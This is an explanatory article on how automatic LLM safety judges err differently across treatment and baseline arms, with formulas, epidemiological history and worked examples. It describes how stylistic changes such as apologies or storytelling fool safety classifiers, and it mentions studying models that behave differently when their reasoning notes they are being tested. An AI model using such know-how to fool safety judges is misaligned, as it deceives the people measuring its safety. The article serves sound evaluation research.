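# Differential judge error between treatment and baseline conditions in safety experiments

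## What a judge's mistakes are and when they differ between arms

Many AI safety experiments compare two versions of a language model. Researchers apply a method meant to make one version safer, leave the other alone, and count how often each behaves badly. People are slow at reading thousands of replies, so an automatic judge often labels each one safe or unsafe. The judge is another language model or a smaller classifier, and it makes mistakes. If its mistakes differ between the two versions, part of the measured effect comes from the judge rather than from a real change in safety. Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification and have studied it since the 1950s.

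In an invented experiment, a team trains a chat model to refuse harmful requests. It sends the same 1,000 prompts to the trained model (the treatment arm) and the original model (the baseline arm), and a judge labels all 2,000 replies. The judge flags 298 baseline replies and 162 treatment replies as unsafe. The measured effect is the treatment rate minus the baseline rate, 16.2% − 29.8% = −13.6 percentage points, where a negative value means the training made the model safer.

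Suppose that careful human raters also read every reply, and that their verdicts are the reference labels, which count as true when checking the judge. The raters find 300 unsafe replies in the baseline arm and 200 in the treatment arm, so the true effect is −10 points. The training worked, but the other 3.6 points of the reduction the judge measured came from its own errors.

### Counting the mistakes in one arm

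The baseline arm's replies fall into four cells:

| Baseline arm | Unsafe by reference label | Safe by reference label | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge flags as unsafe | 270 | 28 | 298 |
| Judge passes as safe | 30 | 672 | 702 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The 30 are false negatives and the 28 are false positives. All the basic quantities come out of this table:

- The **true rate** ($p$) is the share of outputs that are unsafe by the reference label: 300/1,000, or 30%.
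- **Sensitivity** ($Se$) is the share of truly unsafe outputs that the judge flags: 270/300 = 0.90.
- **Specificity** ($Sp$) is the share of truly safe outputs that the judge passes: 672/700 = 0.96.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged outputs that are truly unsafe: 270/298, about 0.91.
- The **signed error** ($b$) is the judged rate minus the true rate: 29.8% − 30% = −0.2 points.

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one column, so each describes the judge's behaviour on outputs of one true kind. Precision is calculated within a row, which mixes the two kinds, so it depends on the true rate of unsafe replies as well as on the judge. If only 3% of the replies were unsafe, this same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a precision of about 0.41, meaning that most of the replies it flagged would be safe.

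A judge can make many mistakes and still have a small signed error. The judge in the table gets 58 replies wrong, but its rate is off by only 0.2 points because the false positives nearly cancel the false negatives. A judge that flagged 30% of replies at random would have an expected signed error of zero, even though its verdicts would carry no information. Youden's $J$, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for the random one and 0.86 for the judge in the table.

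Teams rarely have the resources to get reference labels for every output. Instead, they have people carefully label a subset of the experiment's outputs, called an audit sample, and use those labels to estimate the judge's error rates.

### Equal and unequal error

In the treatment arm the judge flags 32 of the 800 safe replies, so its specificity is 0.96 again. But it flags only 130 of the 200 unsafe ones, so its sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.65.

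Error is non-differential when sensitivity and specificity are both the same in the two arms, and differential when either one differs. Write $A$ for the arm (1 for treatment, 0 for baseline), $Y$ for the reference label and $Y^*$ for the judge's label, with 1 meaning unsafe. Non-differential error then means

$$P(Y^*=1 \mid Y=y, A=1) = P(Y^*=1 \mid Y=y, A=0)$$

for truly unsafe outputs ($y=1$) and for truly safe ones ($y=0$). Once the true label is known, the arm gives no further help in predicting what the judge will do.

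Several other quantities can differ between arms without any differential error. For example, a judge with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.96 in both arms could have a precision of 0.90 on the baseline replies and 0.83 on the treatment replies. Its accuracy (the share of all labels it gets right) would then be 91.2% on baseline and 92.8% on treatment, and its signed error would be −3.2 points and −0.8 points. These gaps appear only because the two arms contain different numbers of unsafe replies. Equal error can still distort the measured effect, which here would be −7.6 points when the true effect is −10.

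### The causal diagram

*Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias* (Hernán and Cole, 2009) represents the distinction with causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The diagram for the judge experiment has the three variables above and a fourth, $U$, which stands for everything other than the true label that influences the judge's label, such as the reply's length, its tone, or chance.

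- With non-differential error, the arrows are $A \to Y$, $Y \to Y^*$ and $U \to Y^*$.
- With differential error, there is also an arrow $A \to U$.

The arrow from $A$ to $Y$ is the effect that the team wants to measure. The extra arrow is a direct influence of the condition on the judge's label, meaning one that bypasses the true label. The condition can influence the judge this way even if nobody tells the judge which model wrote the reply. For example, if the trained model opens every answer with an apology, and the judge tends to mistake apologies for refusals, the condition affects the judge's label through the wording. Under differential error, if careful raters call one reply from each arm unsafe, the judge is not equally likely to flag both.

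Hernán and Cole illustrate this structure with physicians who suspect that statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) damage the liver. These physicians might monitor patients on statins more closely than other patients, so the drug a patient takes affects how well they measure the outcome. Hernán and Cole's full scheme has four types of error, because in most epidemiology the exposure is uncertain too, and errors in exposure and outcome can share a cause. A model experiment is simpler because the team knows which model produced each reply, so it only has to settle whether the arrow from $A$ to $U$ exists.

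Differential error matters most when the method has no effect on safety. Without an arrow from $A$ to $Y$, non-differential error leaves the condition and the judge's label unrelated, so the measured effect is zero on average. Differential error can still create an association between them. Suppose the training had left the true rate at 30% and changed only how replies sound, with the same drop in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.65. The judge would then flag 22.3% of treatment replies and 29.8% of baseline replies, an apparent improvement of 7.5 points. As Hernán and Cole point out, a causal diagram shows the structure of a bias but not its size, so the numbers have to come from another source.

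### Where the distinction comes from

The statistical problem predates language models. In *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables* (1954), the biostatistician Irwin Bross asked how the usual significance tests are affected when some entries in the table are in the wrong cell. He noted that there is almost no risk of error in recording whether a patient lived or died, but a difficult diagnosis can be wrong, and the errors may be mostly missed cases for one disease and mostly false alarms for another. One of his examples resembles the modern judge. A large mental health survey can seldom pay for a psychiatric diagnosis of every respondent, so the researchers develop a questionnaire scale on a subsample and classify everyone else by a cut-off score. The scale is a cheap substitute for an expert and makes appreciable errors in both directions.

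Much of the early work assumed that the error was the same in both groups. Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968), extended the analysis to studies that also put people in the wrong group, for example by recording smokers as nonsmokers. They found that the observed difference between two disease rates could never exceed the true difference, apart from sampling variation. An investigator who knew nothing about the errors could therefore take "some comfort" in having made a conservative comparison. But the proof requires the chance of a wrong diagnosis to be the same with and without the factor under study. Gullen and colleagues did not analyze the case where this chance differs, remarking that it usually counted as something more than misclassification and that perhaps no "nice" relationship existed there. A safety researcher who says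 that judge noise can only shrink an effect makes the same assumption, often without having checked it.

By the 1970s the assumption looked doubtful even in the field it came from. Goldberg's *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference* (1975) concerned medical screening, where actual error rates violated the usual analytical assumptions. Most of the resulting bias came from false positives, particularly from the difference in false-positive rates between the two groups. Copeland and colleagues (1977), in *Bias Due to Misclassification in the Estimation of Relative Risk*, then examined how misclassification affects relative risk, the disease rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. They found that non-differential error biased the estimate towards no effect, while differential error could bias it in either direction.

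*Information bias*, a chapter on measurement error by Leslie Stayner, Neil Pearce and colleagues for the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), describes the two textbook examples, recall bias and interviewer bias. Recall bias arises when researchers ask people with and without a disease about their past exposures. Patients may remember more because they have searched their memories for an explanation, or they may report a stigmatized exposure less accurately than healthy people do. Interviewer bias arises when the interviewer believes in the link under study. An interviewer who thinks that asbestos caused a patient's lung cancer may press the patient for details of asbestos exposure and question the healthy controls less closely.

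In both examples the outcome distorts the measurement of the exposure, but when a judge errs more on one arm, the exposure distorts the measurement of the outcome. The IARC chapter also describes such cases. Firefighters probably undergo more medical screening than the general population, so a study could find more prostate cancer among them even if their true risk were no higher. Women who work night shifts may go to breast cancer screening less often, so their cancers may go undiagnosed.

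### Why a controlled experiment does not remove the problem

Random assignment is the standard defence against confounding, where the two groups differ in something else that also affects the outcome. The invented experiment is even better protected in one respect, because both models answer identical prompts and neither can draw an easier set. But the judge scores the answers afterwards, and randomisation cannot remove bias from error in measuring the outcome, as Heng and Shaw (2022) explain in *A Model-Free and Finite-Population-Exact Framework for Randomized Experiments Subject to Outcome Misclassification*. More data doesn't remove that bias either. With ten times as many prompts, the team would get a narrower confidence interval around −13.6, and the true −10 would be more likely to fall outside it.

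Differential error can arise in two ways in clinical trials. Assessors who know which patients got the treatment may rate them differently, so the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2024) treats blinding as essential in addition to random allocation. The treatment itself can also make the outcome easier or harder to detect, and blinding can't prevent the error this causes.

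Heng and Shaw illustrate that with the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, which randomly assigned men to the drug finasteride or to a placebo. Over seven years, doctors diagnosed prostate cancer in 803 of 4,368 men on finasteride (18.4%) and 1,147 of 4,692 on placebo (24.4%). But they found high-grade tumours in more men on the drug, 280 of 4,358 against 237 of 4,679, and both differences were statistically significant. It would be strange for a drug to prevent a cancer while promoting its most dangerous form, and several follow-up studies proposed misclassification as a possible explanation. A treatment can change the size of an organ or the pattern of a tumour, which changes the odds that a test finds the disease. A safety method that changes how a model writes could likewise change how often a judge makes mistakes, even if the judge doesn't know which arm it is reading.

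### What one pooled score leaves open

A common way to validate a judge is to collect some human labels, pool the outputs from all conditions, and report one number for agreement, often accuracy or the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity). In the invented experiment, three judges each have a specificity of 0.96 in both arms, and the true effect is −10 points in every case.

| Judge | Sensitivity, baseline | Sensitivity, treatment | Judged rate, baseline | Judged rate, treatment | Measured effect (points) |
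| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (the original judge) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 29.8% | 16.2% | −13.6 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 26.8% | 19.2% | −7.6 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.95 | 23.8% | 22.2% | −1.6 |

Pooled over the 2,000 replies, each of the three judges catches 400 of the 500 unsafe replies and wrongly flags 60 of the 1,500 safe ones, which gives an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.83. Any other statistic computed from these pooled counts is also the same for all three. But judge A makes the training look better than it is, and judge C makes it look nearly useless.

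Pooled accuracy limits how far judge errors can shift the measured effect. With 1,000 replies per arm, 92% accuracy means 160 wrong labels, which could shift the effect by at most 16 points, more than the true effect here. At 99% accuracy the limit is 2 points, which is reassuring for an effect of 10 points but much less so for an effect of 3.

Reporting accuracy separately for each arm is of limited help, because accuracy also changes with the true rate. A two-by-two table for each arm, with its sensitivity and specificity, shows whether the judge's errors differ. Validation on a public benchmark, or on baseline outputs alone, can't supply the table for the treated arm, however many labels it includes, because none of the labelled replies came from the treated model.

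## How the judge's errors change the estimated effect

The measured effect depends on the true rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each arm. A short derivation splits the bias into a shrinkage, which occurs even when the judge's error rates are the same in both arms, and a shift, which occurs only when they differ.

### The judged rate in one arm

A judge flags a share $Se$ of the unsafe outputs, correctly, and a share $1-Sp$ of the safe ones, by mistake. If $p$ is the true rate, the judged rate $q$ is therefore

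$$q = Se\,p + (1-Sp)(1-p).$$

If 300 of the 1,000 replies in a baseline arm are unsafe, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 would flag 270 of them, along with 35 of the 700 safe replies. The judged rate would be 30.5%, compared with a true rate of 30%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the same expression as a straight line in the true rate:

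$$q = (1-Sp) + J\,p, \qquad J = Se + Sp - 1.$$

The line starts at the false-positive rate and rises by $J$ points for every point of true rate. For this judge $J$ is 0.85, so the judged rate is too high when less than a third of the replies are unsafe and too low when more than a third are. At a true rate of 1%, the judged rate would be 5.9%.

### Two formulas for the bias

Subtracting the true rate from the judged rate gives the signed error in an arm:

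$$b = (1-Sp)(1-p) - (1-Se)\,p.$$

Write $\Delta = p_1 - p_0$ for the true effect and $\Delta^* = q_1 - q_0$ for the measured one. Each judged rate is the true rate plus the signed error, so

$$\Delta^* - \Delta = b_1 - b_0.$$

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) derives this identity for experiments that compare a model's answers to different follow-up prompts. Crayton credits the general form to epidemiologists of the 1950s and 1970s, and adds that evaluators of language models rarely report it for the comparison they care about. The identity is exact, but $b$ depends on both the judge's error rates and the true rate, so it can differ between arms even when sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

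A second formula separates them. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks when a software company can release a change to a product on the strength of an automatic evaluation, without testing it on users. To get his formula, imagine that the judge read the treatment outputs with its baseline error rates. The measured effect would then be the difference between two points on the same straight line, which is $J_0\Delta$. What remains is the change in the treatment arm's judged rate when the real error rates replace the imagined ones:

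$$\Delta^* = J_0\,\Delta + (Se_1 - Se_0)\,p_1 - (Sp_1 - Sp_0)(1-p_1).$$

The gap term is the sum of the last two terms. It is zero when the error rates are equal in both arms, which leaves $\Delta^* = J\Delta$. Its two weights, $p_1$ and $1-p_1$, add up to one, so the gap term cannot exceed the larger of the two gaps. Schultzberg assumes that the judge's error rates are constant across tasks, but the identity only requires each $Se$ and $Sp$ to be the average for its arm.

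Both formulas give the measured effect of −13.6 points in the experiment with the original judge A, where the true effect was −10 points. The first formula adds the difference in signed errors to the true effect. Those errors were −3.8 points in the treatment arm and −0.2 in the baseline arm, a difference of −3.6. In the second formula, $J_0\Delta$ is 0.86 × −10 = −8.6 and the gap term is (0.65 − 0.90) × 0.20 = −5.0, which sum to −13.6. The difference in sensitivity moved the result by −5.0 points, but the total bias was only −3.6 because the shrinkage of the true effect from −10 to −8.6 offset 1.4 points.

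The split can also start from the treatment arm's error rates, with $J_1$ replacing $J_0$ and $p_0$ replacing $p_1$. This changes the sizes of the two parts but not their sum.

### Four cases

The first three cases use the baseline arm above, with a true rate of 30%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The fourth case is Schultzberg's, where a positive label means the reply passes. All effects are in percentage points.

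| Case | True effect | $J_0\Delta$ | Gap term | $b_1 - b_0$ | Measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal error, treated rate 20% | −10.0 | −8.5 | 0 | +1.5 | −8.5 |
| No true effect, treated sensitivity 0.70 | 0 | 0 | −6.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| No true effect, equal accuracy | 0 | 0 | −7.0 | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| Sign reversal | +2.0 | +1.7 | −1.95 | −2.25 | −0.25 |

When the judge has the same error rates in both conditions, it flags 22.0% of the treatment replies and 30.5% of the baseline replies. The estimated effect is −8.5 percentage points, 15% smaller than the true effect of −10 points.

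If a team compares several safety methods and the judge errs equally on all of them, this kind of error shrinks every effect by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. Schultzberg notes that this depends on $J$ being stable. If the team changes the judge's prompt between experiments and $J$ drops from 0.85 to 0.60, a true effect of −10 is measured as −8.5 in the first experiment and −6 in the second.

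Suppose that the treatment has no effect on safety, and 30% of replies are unsafe in both arms. The judge's specificity is 0.95 in both arms, but it catches 90% of the unsafe replies in the baseline arm and only 70% in the treatment arm. With 1,000 replies per arm, it flags 305 in the baseline arm (270 unsafe and 35 safe) and 245 in the treatment arm (210 unsafe and 35 safe). The measured rate falls from 30.5% to 24.5%, and the team reports that its method cut unsafe behaviour by about a fifth. The whole reduction comes from 60 unsafe replies that the judge missed in the treatment arm but would have flagged at its baseline sensitivity.

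Comparing the judge's accuracy in the two arms can miss the problem, because accuracy can be equal even when the judge makes different kinds of errors in each arm. Suppose again that both true rates are 30%, but the judge has a sensitivity of 0.783 and a specificity of 1.00 on the treatment replies.

| Per 1,000 replies | Baseline | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe replies missed | 30 | 65 |
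| Safe replies flagged | 35 | 0 |
| Total errors | 65 | 65 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Judged rate | 30.5% | 23.5% |

The judge makes the same number of mistakes in each arm, and the F1 scores are close, at 0.89 and 0.88. But false positives and false negatives nearly cancel in the baseline arm, while every mistake in the treatment arm is a false negative, which lowers the judged rate. The measured effect is −7 points, which is worse than in the previous case.

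Differences in judge error between arms can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. In Schultzberg's example, a change to a product raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%. The judge's specificity is 0.95 for both versions, but its sensitivity is 0.90 for the old version and 0.87 for the new one. As a result, the measured pass rate falls by 0.25 percentage points even though the true rate rises by 2.0.

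The example also applies to safety if "pass" means "safe". The judge then wrongly flags as unsafe 13% of the treated model's safe replies and 10% of the baseline model's. The true unsafe rate falls from 37% to 35%, but the judged rate rises from 41.45% to 41.7%.

The estimate of a positive effect turns negative when the gap term is below $-J_0\Delta$. Here a 2.6-point loss of sensitivity is enough, because the true effect is small. If the true effect were 10 points and the treated pass rate were the same, it would take a loss of about 13 points.

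Schultzberg also works out what a team could conclude if it knew $J_0$ and that neither gap exceeded 3 points, but had no separate estimate for each arm. A measured effect of −0.25 would then be compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points, so the team would learn almost nothing about whether the true effect was positive or negative.

### Which way the bias points

Copeland and colleagues had already found that differential error can bias a result in either direction, and the formulas show what determines the direction. The table below shows the effect of making the judge slightly worse in one respect, in one arm. Safety methods are meant to lower the unsafe rate, while attack studies test whether something like a jailbreak prompt raises it, so the same shift can make a safety method look more effective and an attack look less effective, or the reverse.

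| Extra errors | Measured effect moves | Shift per extra point of error | A safety method looks | An attack looks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed unsafe outputs, treatment | Down | $p_1$ | Better | Weaker |
| Missed unsafe outputs, baseline | Up | $p_0$ | Worse | Stronger |
| False alarms, treatment | Up | $1-p_1$ | Worse | Stronger |
| False alarms, baseline | Down | $1-p_0$ | Better | Weaker |

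De Smedt, Merrall and colleagues (2018), in *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification*, simulated vaccine studies and found which way each of the four types of judge error shifts the estimated effect. Vaccines are comparable to safety methods because both are meant to lower the rate of something bad. In their influenza scenario, the vaccine prevents 70% of cases, 15% of unvaccinated children catch influenza, and 30% of all children get a similar illness from another cause. They generated 1,000 populations of 50,000 children for each setting and worsened one error rate at a time. False alarms among the vaccinated biased the estimate most, followed by missed cases among the unvaccinated, and both made the vaccine look worse. Missed cases among the vaccinated and false alarms among the unvaccinated made it look slightly better.

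The difference in size comes from the weights. With their influenza figures, if the only error were a specificity of 0.90 among the vaccinated, the apparent effectiveness would fall from 70% to 50%. If the only error were a sensitivity of 0.90 in that group, it would rise only to 73%. Specificity matters more here because far more of the vaccinated children have another illness that could be misdiagnosed as influenza than have influenza that could be missed.

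In safety experiments on rare behaviour, a change in the judge's specificity between arms biases the estimated effect more than an equal change in its sensitivity. If 2% of outputs are unsafe in both arms, a fall in the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.70 in the treatment arm shifts the estimated effect by 0.4 percentage points. A fall in its specificity from 0.95 to 0.93 in that arm shifts the estimate by almost 2 points, nearly as much as the true rate. This is consistent with Goldberg's finding that unequal false positives caused most of the bias in medical screening.

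A judge that is less accurate on the treatment arm can bias the estimated effect in either direction. In the earlier example with a false improvement of 6 points, if the judge's specificity on treatment replies also drops from 0.95 to about 0.864, the errors from lower sensitivity and lower specificity cancel, and the judge correctly reports no effect. They cancel only because the true rate is 30%. With the same four error rates, the judge would report a rise of 5.7 points if the true rate were 10% in both arms, and a fall of 8.6 points if it were 60%.

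A gap in error rates between conditions can also cancel the shrinkage. In the equal-error case, where the true effect is −10, lowering the treated sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.825 makes the measured effect exactly −10. The judge with differential error then happens to give a more accurate estimate than the one with equal error.

Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, show that a small false-positive rate shared by both groups can outweigh a difference in sensitivity between them. They simulated studies of 10,000 people and compared the odds of a positive test with and without the vaccine. With perfect specificity, the direction of the bias depended on which group had the higher sensitivity. When the test caught 97.5% of cases among the vaccinated and 92.5% among the unvaccinated, the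 estimated odds ratio was typically 9% too high, which made the vaccine look less effective. When they swapped the two sensitivities, it was 4% too low. But when specificity was 0.99 in both groups, every scenario was biased towards no effect, by 8% to 38%, whichever group had the higher sensitivity.

So a claim about the direction of the bias requires knowing the size of both gaps and having at least a rough idea of the true rates. "The judge is stricter on our method, so our estimate is conservative" may be right, but only if the judge is stricter on both unsafe and safe outputs. Flagging a larger share of the treated model's outputs in both categories pushes the measured effect up, which makes a safety method look less effective and an attack look more effective.

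### The rule of bias towards no effect

Many researchers rely on a simpler rule, that non-differential error biases an estimate towards no effect. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, list careless use of this rule among five common myths about measurement error. For the experiment described here, the rule follows from $\Delta^* = J\Delta$, given a two-valued label, known arms, equal error rates and a $J$ between zero and one. It applies to the average estimate over many repetitions of the experiment, and to the difference between two rates rather than their ratio. If any of these conditions is missing, the rule can fail or need rewording.

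If $J$ is zero, the measured effect is zero on average, whatever the true effect. If $J$ is negative, the judge is worse than chance and the effect changes sign. A judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.40, for example, turns a true effect of −10 into +2. This could happen if a script swapped the judge's "safe" and "unsafe" answers most of the time. *Things Don't Always Go as Expected* (Whitcomb and Naimi, 2020) simulates the equivalent problem for errors in recording who was exposed to a risk. The exposure doubled the risk of disease, but with sensitivity and specificity of 0.40 the average estimated risk ratio was 0.93, which would suggest that exposure slightly reduced the risk.

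Suppose a judge labels each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. In both arms, it mislabels 20% of fully compliant replies as partially compliant and makes no other errors.

| Share of replies | Baseline, true | Baseline, judged | Treatment, true | Treatment, judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Partial compliance | 10% | 16% | 10% | 12% |
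| Full compliance | 30% | 24% | 10% | 8% |

The true rate of partial compliance is the same in both arms, but the judged rate is 4 points lower in the treatment arm. The judge's error rates are equal across the arms when there are three labels, but they become unequal when the labels are merged into "partial" and "everything else". Specificity is then 0.93 in the baseline arm and 0.98 in the treatment arm, because the baseline arm contains more full compliance for the judge to mislabel as partial. Van Smeden and colleagues give the same warning about merging categories and about cutting a continuous measure into groups.

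Comparisons involving three groups can be biased in a similar way. Hempenius, Groenwold and colleagues (2021), in *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology*, compared two drugs that both doubled risk, so the true ratio between them was 1.0. The records counted some patients as users although they had not taken their pills (20% for one drug and 40% for the other). These errors were unrelated to who fell ill, but the estimated ratio was 0.89, which made the drug that patients skipped more often look safer.

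**Errors that share a cause.** In the main comparison, each transcript's arm is known without error, but in some studies the judge also labels the groups. For example, a team might ask whether a model misbehaves less when its reasoning mentions that it is being tested, and use one judge to label both the mention and the misbehaviour. Suppose that half the transcripts mention a test, 20% contain misbehaviour, and the two are unrelated. Suppose also that a random tenth of the transcripts confuse the judge, and it answers "yes" to both questions for those. It will find misbehaviour in 34.5% of the transcripts it labels as mentioning a test and in 20% of the others. Neither error depends on the truth about the other variable, but because both occur in the same transcripts, they create a 14.5-point difference where there is none.

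Errors in the group label can also depend directly on the outcome. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a language model to label LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. The model tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs. Its labels passed a precision check, but the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small. Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-Differences Models*, studied policy evaluations that compare changes over time in treated and untreated groups, in which some units may be misclassified. In their simulations, non-differential errors shrank the estimated effect, and differential errors reversed its sign.

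Even when judge errors bias estimates towards no effect on average, a single experiment can overstate the effect by chance. Whitcomb and Naimi simulated 500 studies of 5,000 people each, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and perfect specificity. Misclassification lowered the average risk ratio only from 1.99 to 1.98, but in 46% of the studies, the estimate from misclassified data was larger than the estimate from correct data. With specificity still perfect, such overestimates occurred in 40% of studies even at a sensitivity of 0.40. They became rare or vanished only when specificity fell to 0.95 or below.

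The equal-error case above lies between these extremes. If the judge's errors on different replies are independent, its labels would exaggerate the effect, compared with perfect labels on the same replies, in about 9% of experiments with 1,000 replies per arm and about 27% of those with 200. Publication can make this worse. Van Smeden and colleagues point out that if researchers select the statistically significant results from small, noisy studies, those results are likely to overestimate the effects considerably.

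Researchers often report a relative reduction, such as "the method halved the rate of unsafe replies". When specificity is perfect and sensitivity is equal in both conditions, both rates shrink by the same factor, so the ratio between them is unchanged. De Smedt and colleagues derive this for vaccine effectiveness, which is one minus such a ratio. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, illustrate it with an imaginary trial in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of control patients respond. With perfect specificity and 50% sensitivity, the measured rates are 40% and 20%. The difference falls from 40 to 20 percentage points, but the ratio is still 2.

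Non-differential error leaves the relative risk unbiased only if specificity is perfect. Eusebi and colleagues state this result without the condition, which is too general. In the trial of Cappelleri and Chambers, a specificity of 0.95 with perfect sensitivity already lowers the ratio to 1.88, and the bias is much greater for rare outcomes. Suppose a safety method halves the unsafe rate from 2% to 1%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in both arms. The judged rates are 6.7% and 5.85%, so a 50% reduction looks like 13%. The difference between the rates is less distorted, at −0.85 percentage points instead of −1.

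When a judge gives a score instead of a label, random errors that average zero in both arms make the difference between the average scores noisier but do not bias it.

Using the rule to correct an estimate does not make the sign of the effect more certain. A researcher with a measured effect of −8.5 and a known $J$ of 0.85 can divide to get −10, but the larger number is not stronger evidence that the method works. The division widens the confidence interval by the same factor, so the ratio of the estimate to its standard error stays the same. *Accounting for independent nondifferential misclassification does not increase certainty* (Greenland and Gustafson, 2006) makes this point about the direction of an association.

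### Why more prompts do not remove the bias

Adding prompts can offset the precision lost to judge error. In the equal-error case, a team needs about 1,430 prompts per arm to detect the effect as reliably as it would with 1,000 perfectly labeled prompts per arm. Van Smeden and colleagues cite cases where very unreliable measurements require a sample 50 times as large. But even with more prompts, the estimate settles at −8.5 rather than −10, because neither formula for the bias depends on the number of prompts.

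When the error is differential, a larger experiment can be more misleading than a smaller one. The next table shows the results of an ordinary 5% significance test on the false 6-point improvement, assuming all replies are independent.

| Prompts per arm | Typical 95% interval (points) | Chance of a "significant" effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −18.3 to +6.3 | 16% |
| 1,000 | −9.9 to −2.1 | 85% |
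| 10,000 | −7.2 to −4.8 | Over 99% |

There is no true effect, so the test should give a significant result only 5% of the time. With 100 prompts it does so three times as often, and with 10,000 it is almost certain to. A confidence interval accounts for random variation in the prompts and replies, but not for the 60 replies per thousand that the judge misses, an error that would recur in every repetition.

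Differential judge error can also give a small effect the wrong sign, and adding tasks can make this more likely. Schultzberg considers a true improvement of 1.6 points on a baseline pass rate of 60%, again with a sensitivity 3 points lower for the new version. With 1,000 tasks per arm, the measured effect has the wrong sign 58% of the time. By a normal approximation, that rises to about 76% with 10,000 tasks per arm and 99% with 100,000. With a perfect judge, the chance of a wrong sign would fall from about 23% with 1,000 tasks per arm to 1% with 10,000.

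## Why a judge errs more on one arm's outputs

The judge normally gets the same instructions for both arms, but its error rates can still differ because the treatment changes what it reads. The treatment may change the wording of the replies, the severity of the unsafe ones, or which replies pass an earlier filter. The code that sends replies to the judge can also handle the two arms differently.

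### Style

The earlier example of a model that opens every answer with an apology resembles a real experiment. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges on 2,303 pairs of replies to prompts about risks such as misinformation, self-harm and toxicity. Each judge had to say which reply in a pair was safer or call a tie. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then edited replies in ways that should not affect their safety. They added an opening apology, an invented source or a closing offer of help, or reworded the reply at greater length. They also swapped the order of the two replies.

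The first test paired each reply with a copy that added an apology before the same harmful text, so the right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by 97 percentage points (its share of wins minus its share of losses). Eight other judges also preferred it, by 39 to 83 points. Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points, and Command R Plus showed almost no preference. This test exaggerates the problem, because when two texts are nearly identical, even a slight preference can decide every pair.

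The second test is more realistic and has the same structure as a safety experiment. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took pairs of replies from two different models, edited all the replies from one model, and measured how much that model's win rate changed. An apology raised the win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 1 point with Mistral Large, but lowered it by 8 points with Command R. An invented source lowered it by up to 8 points. The longer wording and the offer of help changed it by about 2 points at most. So a treatment that only taught a model to apologise could appear to improve safety by 15 points with one judge and to reduce it with another. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to newer judges, as all 11 models date from 2023 and 2024.

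A judge's overall agreement with human raters poorly predicted its resistance to these edits. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that if most of the safe replies in a validation set contain an apology, a judge that reacts only to apologies will agree with the raters most of the time. It will make errors when a treatment breaks the link between apologising and being safe. They also tried panels of judges that decide by majority vote. The best panel combined models with opposite biases and was much less sensitive than single judges, but apologies and the order of the replies still influenced it.

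A judge that compares pairs has no sensitivity or specificity, so these results don't convert directly into the bias formulas. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues tested judges that label one reply at a time in *Know Thy Judge* (2025). They took 100 human-labeled replies, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news report and a story. New human labels matched the old ones in at least 99% of cases, so the rewriting changed the style but almost never changed whether a reply was safe.

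The table gives their error rates for the original replies and the stories. The last column applies these rates to an experiment in which 30% of replies are unsafe in both arms and the treatment only makes the model write in a storytelling style.

| Judge | Unsafe replies missed, original → story | Safe replies flagged, original → story | Measured effect (true effect is 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
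| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | −12.8 points |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | −10.2 points |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | −7.2 points |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | +4.8 points |

The first three judges flag fewer stories of either kind, and both changes make the treatment look safer than it is. LLaMA Guard 3 flags more of both kinds.

A judge can bias the comparison by being more accurate on one arm. When Eiras and colleagues rewrote the replies as bullet lists, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy rose from 83% to 85%, mainly because it flagged fewer safe replies. In the same imagined experiment, that improvement alone would produce a measured effect of −4.8 points.

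With only 50 replies of each kind, the smaller differences are uncertain. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 unsafe replies in the original style and 18 as stories, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. LLaMA Guard 3 raised only three more false alarms, which could be chance. The experiment shows that a change of style can cause a large difference in error rates, but an actual treatment will usually change style less than rewriting every reply as a story.

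### Severity

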